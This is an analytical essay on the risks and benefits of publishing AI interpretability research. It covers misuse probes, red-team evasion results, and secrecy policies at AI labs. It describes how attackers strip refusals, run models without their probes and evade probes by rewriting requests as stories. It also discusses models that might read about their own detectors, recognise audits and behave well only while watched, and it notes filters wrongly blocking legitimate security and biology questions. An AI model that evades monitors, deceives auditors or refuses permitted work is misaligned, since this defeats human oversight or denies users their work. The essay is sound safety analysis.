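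However, a thief could also fine-tune the stolen model, so published findings add little here too. The thief could run the model without the separate filters that Anthropic uses alongside it, and so wouldn't have to defeat them.

A weakness that transfers between models is a more realistic danger for most companies. In 2023, researchers used open-weight models to find strings of text that made leading chatbots ignore their safeguards, and some of the strings also worked on closed models. The researchers didn't need to understand the models' internals, but knowing how a safeguard works might make such searches faster, especially if different companies' models refuse in similar ways. The steering studies tested only open-weight models, so they can't settle this.

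### Probes that screen for misuse

Defenders can use probes on the internals of closed models to detect misuse. In the discussion of *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda said that nobody had really shown any other important use for internals yet.

Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation. A company can have a second language model check every conversation, but this could double its costs if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations the main model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. A probe that reads all of Gemma's layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as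 many.

Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, built a filter for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens every conversation and passes the most suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to a language model trained as a classifier. The final score combines the outputs of both. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the filter flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier design that ran a language model on everything.

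Testers then spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to beat it. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack worked on all eight. Anthropic's previous generation of filters had shown 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find about 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. So the cost saving is much better established than the gain in robustness.

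The probe also makes different mistakes from the language model. Its scores agreed less with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This makes the probe more useful as a second check, and combining a probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

Google DeepMind has also put misuse probes into Gemini, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes are about as accurate overall as a language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system that sends 8% of requests to the language model makes slightly fewer errors than either alone, though the difference is uncertain.

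Kramár and colleagues' results against deliberate evasion are much weaker. The probe they selected missed 2.4% of attacks that used existing jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model used as a classifier. But when another model rewrote the attacks as parts of a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. The rewriting didn't depend on knowing how the probe worked, so keeping the design secret wouldn't have prevented it.

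Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against cyber misuse in Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. In a test of building software exploits, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but nobody was trying to evade them. Evading them is harder than it was with older models, but some attackers succeed. According to SC Media, automated attacks on mostly simple tasks succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. The UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single requests within hours and extended it to some multi-step tasks within about two days, but it didn't get the model to complete a long attack.

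The filters also stop legitimate work. One security expert complained that asking Fable to "write secure code" triggered them. In August, Anthropic announced an update in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that, in testing, sent about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Many of the blocked questions had been about everyday health or education.

### Testing the defender's advantage

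Hobbhahn's *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* borrows its main idea from biosecurity. Making a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine favours attackers, because the virus will exist even if the vaccine doesn't work out. Vaccines against whole families of viruses favour defenders, because nobody has to make a new virus to develop them. Hobbhahn thinks interpretability is more like these vaccines, because researchers can study small or existing models without building a more dangerous one, and a good tool should work on many models.

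Hobbhahn also argues that developers can examine a model before they deploy it and act at once on what they find, for instance by shutting it down. Someone who wants to make the model more capable still has to turn the finding into an improvement. He also thinks alignment more or less requires interpretability, while capabilities researchers can get by with trial and error.

He was comparing alignment with capabilities, so whether his arguments apply to people who attack safeguards is a separate question. The last argument holds up fairly well. Attackers can fine-tune open-weight models and try any number of prompts on closed ones, and they rarely need to know why an attack works. Defenders have to check every conversation at an affordable cost, which is hard to do without a probe.

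The argument about speed depends on who controls the model. A company that hosts its own model can fix a weakness for all its users on the day somebody reports it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a newly published weakness remains in every copy, and attackers can use it without the extra work that Hobbhahn expects of capabilities researchers. Attackers can also run the model without its misuse probe.

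Defenders probably gain more than attackers from published findings when the defenders run the model themselves. With open weights, attackers have the advantage, mostly because they have the weights, and published findings make that advantage somewhat larger. Hobbhahn suggests sharing the riskier results only with a select group.

### Models that read about their own detectors

A reply to Hobbhahn's post suggests that the attacker could be an AI. Developers train models on much of the internet, including papers about interpretability. The reply argues that once a tool is online, researchers should assume that, in the worst case, a misaligned superintelligence knows how the tool works, what they expect to see and how to manipulate the tool. The reply recommends sharing tools through an encrypted or offline library.

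A model that had read a paper about a detector would still need a reason to evade it, a way to relate the paper's general description to its own activations, and enough control over those activations to change the detector's reading while carrying out its plan. Papers usually describe a kind of probe without giving the exact numbers in the one a company uses. The argument is therefore speculative, though it should be taken more seriously as models become more capable.

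A model could more easily use what it has read to recognise a test than to control its activations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests, and Anthropic expects this ability to matter more in future assessments. A model that knows how researchers usually audit for deception might behave well during an audit without controlling its activations.

Developers could leave such papers out of the training data, which would hinder outside researchers much less than keeping the papers secret. But a model that can search the web could still find them. Companies also want AI to help with interpretability research, and a model trained without material on the field would be worse at it.

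### Protecting models when attackers know how they work

For open-weight models, the most direct remedy is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Removing a refusal is much less useful to an attacker if the model doesn't know the answer. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks makes a related point about Fable in SC Media, calling its protections "speed bumps rather than barricades" because they are layered on top of abilities that are still in the model.

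Filtering has limits too. An attacker could supply some of the missing information in a prompt or train the model on it. Filtering probably works best for narrow subjects, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous. Kramár and colleagues note that requests for help with cyberattacks look very similar to requests for help with ordinary defensive security work. A developer who removed everything useful for attacking software would also remove much of what programmers need to protect it.

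Developers can also use knowledge of internals to make safety training harder to undo. Cunningham and colleagues mention two methods, both from 2024. Short-circuiting trains a model so that the activations leading to a harmful answer no longer produce one. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations during training and teaches the model to behave well anyway. Unlike a separate filter, these protections are part of the weights, so they stay with a model that someone downloads, though an attacker can still try to train them away.

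Companies that host their models can publish the general design of their detectors and keep the exact weights, thresholds and training examples private. This is close to what Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done. Outside researchers can then criticise the method, while attackers find it harder to practise on an exact copy. But attackers can still learn a lot from which requests get through, so a filter that depends on keeping its design secret offers weak protection. Companies also need to retrain detectors as new attacks appear.

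Defenders also benefit from not depending on one mechanism that an attacker can easily find. Combining refusals built into the model with a probe and a separate classifier gives an attacker more to defeat, provided that they fail on different requests. An open-weight developer can count only on the protections inside the weights, and several of these may be no harder to remove than one if a little fine-tuning disables them all.

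Developers should therefore test how dangerous a model is when it doesn't refuse harmful requests. Anthropic ran many of its biological and chemical tests on an early version of Mythos 5 that hadn't been trained to refuse them. This testing matters even more before an open-weight release, because the developer can't take the model back. If the version without refusals would be too dangerous to release, the normal version probably is too, whether or not anyone has published a paper on how its refusals work.

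## Ways to share findings while limiting the harm

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), by Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, expands the idea of showing riskier results to a select group into a proposal for differential publishing. Researchers would compare how much a finding would help safety with how much it would help capabilities. They would show risky work to a few trusted people and organisations first, and publish the rest widely.

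The narrowest release is a private document shared with a few colleagues. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum is public, but an unusually large share of its readers care about AI safety. A preprint reaches academics, and a conference paper reaches the widest mix of readers. Authors can't fully control who sees their work, since a post can go viral, as a Twitter thread about one of Nanda's studies did.

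Hobbhahn and Chan consider foundational insights the riskiest findings, because they can lead to new architectures or training methods. Probes seem less risky, and another example of a known kind of circuit carries very little risk. They advise caution when in doubt, since nobody can take back a published idea. They think a narrow release keeps most of the direct safety benefit, because that benefit comes from a small community working on similar problems, and that the main losses are in recruiting and academic careers.

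The scheme has a problem that its authors don't resolve. Like Bushnaq, they suspect that a finding's usefulness for capabilities is roughly proportional to its usefulness for safety. If that were strictly true, the ratio would be the same for every finding, and researchers couldn't use it to decide what to hold back. They could only go by size, holding back the big findings and publishing the small ones. Comparing the two benefits helps only when they aren't proportional, as seems to be the case for detectors.

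### Applying the rule to two invented findings

Suppose a team builds a probe that detects when a coding agent falsely says it has run its tests. The probe would help anyone supervising agents but would be of little use for designing a stronger model, so the rule favours publishing it.

The main danger here is that the probe could stop working as a test, either because a developer adds it to a reward or because a future model reads about it. Hobbhahn and Chan compare this to leaking a test set and want researchers to keep some tests in reserve. They rated the danger well below spillover, but that ranking is harder to defend now that companies sell tools for training on internals. The team could publish its method and error rates while giving the exact probe and the test examples only to auditors. Others could still build a similar probe, so this would protect the particular test more than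 the general idea.

Suppose another team works out how transformers store more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers might use this to find concepts that sparse autoencoders miss. Hobbhahn and Chan thought such a breakthrough could also cut the compute that transformers need to about a tenth. Under their rule, the team would first show the work to a few trusted researchers, who could repeat the experiments and consider what new designs it suggests. The rule doesn't specify how long the team should wait or who decides if the team and the trusted researchers disagree.

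They would probably disagree. Nanda replied in the same post that this was one of the field's biggest open problems, and thought solving it was well worth the effect on capabilities. A participant in the 2023 discussion of H3 expected a solution to do more harm than good unless powerful AI was already close.

Giving safety researchers a head start also helps less than one might hope. In the earlier invented timeline, a finding speeds up all work by 25%, and safety methods arrive 1.6 years too late if safety and capability researchers start using it at the same time. The delay falls to 1.5 years if safety researchers get the finding six months earlier, and to 1.2 years if they get it two years earlier. Even these figures assume that a small trusted group gets the full speed-up without the extra people that publication might attract.

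### A closed network, narrower research, or no research

Soares's network would depend on its members keeping their promise not to advance capabilities. In a reply to Hobbhahn and Chan, Bushnaq wanted researchers to set up vetting and nondisclosure agreements early, even if some relied only on honour, because otherwise they might have to build the system near the end, when they had the least time to spare. One reply to *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* also proposed central lists of trusted people and a forum off the public internet.

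A leak becomes more likely as the network grows. Conjecture, an AI safety company, calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 21%. If each person's chance is 99%, the figure rises to 74%. By the same arithmetic, a network of 150 people, about the size Goodfire once guessed for the whole field, would have a 22% chance of avoiding a leak even if each person's chance were 99%. Sharing each secret with only a small group would help, but fewer people could then contribute to the work on it.

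Another reply to Soares was that if the researchers most worried about AI hold back, the fastest progress may come from teams that share everything and assume that more capable models will be aligned automatically.

Researchers could restrict what they study instead of who reads their findings. The participant who worried about H3 wanted them to focus on models' values and report only results relevant to them. Capability improvements are easier to find, so a broad search will tend to turn up more of them. Anthropic's broad study of transformers inspired H3 and Hyena, while a narrower project on values produced a steering method, but two projects are too few to establish a pattern. Someone else objected that broad research can reveal problems nobody knew to look for.

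Casper goes further and advises researchers to avoid work that is too risky to publish, because he worries that other people may copy or misuse it. When researchers do take on risky work, he wants it done by people who wouldn't profit from a windfall. That condition would be hard to meet in a field where many researchers work for AI companies.

| Scheme | Main cost | Who would enforce it | Danger it mainly addresses |
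|---|---|---|---|
| Differential publishing | Fewer people can build on risky findings | The team or its employer | Spillover and exposed weaknesses |
| Closed network | Slower research, fewer recruits | Members, through promises or contracts | Spillover |
| Research aimed at values | Unexpected problems may go unnoticed | Researchers and funders | Spillover |
| Avoiding risky work | Its safety benefits are lost too | Researchers and funders | Spillover and exposed weaknesses |

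A closed network or a partial release could also keep a held-out detector away from people who would train on it. None of the four schemes makes false assurance less likely, and all depend on people who may not share the concern. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, for example, Potts urges the field to seek methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models, and a researcher who takes that advice has little reason to join a network that forbids it.

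### How earlier secrecy policies turned out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares then ran, tried secrecy before most of this debate began. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a particular safety benefit.

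Soares used two comparisons to explain why the decision was hard. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a safety discovery like that should go to everyone. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a picture by itself, but it was central to inventing the machine learning methods that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two its own discoveries would resemble, and working it out might take years.

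Researchers also reported avoiding ideas that might help capabilities. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out. Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the main secret project had "largely failed". He listed poor execution, the difficulty of the subject and a flaw in the theory as possible causes, but not secrecy, and he wasn't sure which was responsible. In 2023 MIRI shifted its priorities towards policy and public communication. A MIRI employee later called its 2020–21 research push the right bet, but said it had produced "(essentially) nothing".

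This case is poor evidence for or against secrecy. The project looked for ways to build AI without the usual training by gradient descent, so it wasn't interpretability research in the sense used here. It failed, so it may have had nothing dangerous to leak. Outside critics might have spotted its problems sooner, but there was no similar open project to compare it with. The reports of freer thinking are the most direct evidence that the policy had any effect, and they describe the researchers' experience, not the effect on AI capabilities.

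Conjecture's 2022 policy had more detailed rules. Each project was secret, private or public, and every secret project had a written list of the people who knew about it. A coordinator had access to everything. Conjecture would dismiss anyone who leaked information deliberately, even a senior leader. A private project could become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. The policy even covered Conjecture's interest in a published technique for training networks faster, since revealing that interest might draw attention to the technique.

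Conjecture acknowledged that most ideas are useful only because they help other people think, and that they lose their value if nobody hears them. Secrecy also made the company harder to judge. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* noted that some of Conjecture's research might not be public. By then the company had moved from interpretability to a different approach to safe AI, though the review doesn't link that change to the secrecy policy.

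Hobbhahn has since put differential publishing into practice at Apollo Research, which he runs. When it launched in 2023, Apollo Research accepted that good interpretability work might eventually improve capabilities and promised to control what it published. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), every new project starts at the most private level, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to justify doing so. Apollo Research still publishes some work openly, such as its framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning, released on 3 December 2026. Outsiders can't see what failed the review or whether withholding it prevented any harm.

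### What the leading companies release

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says the company generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress. The company counts research that makes language models more efficient as capabilities work, but it puts interpretability under "alignment science".

Sorting research by its purpose can miss its effects. The same document presents the discovery of a mechanism behind much of in-context learning, apparently induction heads, as an interpretability success. Differential publishing would at least have required someone to ask how the discovery might help capabilities, though they might not have foreseen the H3 or Hyena architectures.

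Anthropic still releases a lot of this research. Its interpretability team posts preliminary results in *Circuits Updates* and asks readers to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting. The May 2026 update includes work on predicting which features will steer a model's behaviour. In July the team publicly posted a much broader claim, listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on, control and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. This is about as close as published work comes to the invented account of how transformers store concepts.

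Google DeepMind's reported restrictions on publishing research have a commercial motive. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today.

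An embargo like this slows the spread of findings to rivals, but it gives a head start to the company's own model builders rather than to safety researchers elsewhere. DeepMind has still published some of its safety work since then, including its study of misuse probes for Gemini, which included results that made the probes look weak.

OpenAI has published its work on explaining neurons with GPT-4 and its investigation of rewards that accidentally depended on chains of thought. Goodfire publishes papers and some code, and also sells its methods through Silico. McGrath's essay did not explain the algorithms for the pirate-speak example. If a company sold such a method without publishing it, customers could use it to improve their models, but outside researchers would struggle to check whether it caused obfuscation.

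There is no good evidence that any of these policies has changed how fast capabilities or safety methods develop. To find out, someone would need to know what each organisation withheld, when others rediscovered it and what they did with it. The organisations could record this privately and release it years later, when the findings no longer mattered.

### Why secret results are hard to trust

Secrecy can reduce spillover but make false assurance worse. If a company says that a secret detector found no deception in its new model, outsiders can't test the detector on random networks, measure how often it misses deception or look for another explanation of the result. In the case that Lan and colleagues describe, a third study could resolve the conflict between two papers because both were available to check.

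Selective publication may be worse than complete silence. Suppose a company tries 20 useless detectors, each with a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the company publishes only that result, outsiders will see a successful detector but not the failures. Something similar could happen without dishonesty if several teams each publish only the detectors that pass.

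Companies also have reasons to hide bad news. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind stopped some papers because they compared Gemini unfavourably with competitors. That report concerns research in general, not interpretability, but a company that reviews papers to avoid helping rivals can use the same process to block embarrassing ones, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applied.

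A company could show secret results to independent evaluators without publishing them. In posts from September and October 2026, Apollo Research called for evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same access as employees and report publicly on specific safety claims. It argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Evaluators with this access could check a detector's track record while its design stayed secret.

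Evaluators would still depend on the company they were checking. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in this proposal. Its rules forbid payment that depends on the result, forbid grants or investments from the companies it evaluates, and exclude staff with a financial interest in the company. These rules remove some conflicts, but a company could still decline to rehire an evaluator who criticised it. A small group of insiders might also overlook the same problems as the company, while a larger group of outside readers might notice them.

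Companies can publish some of the most useful information at little risk. Anthropic now plans to release a risk report every three to six months. These reports could list how many detectors the company tried, how many planted flaws each one missed, and whether any detector had influenced training. None of this would help a rival build a stronger model. An evaluator could confirm the information, preferably against a list of planned tests that the company had handed over before running any of them.
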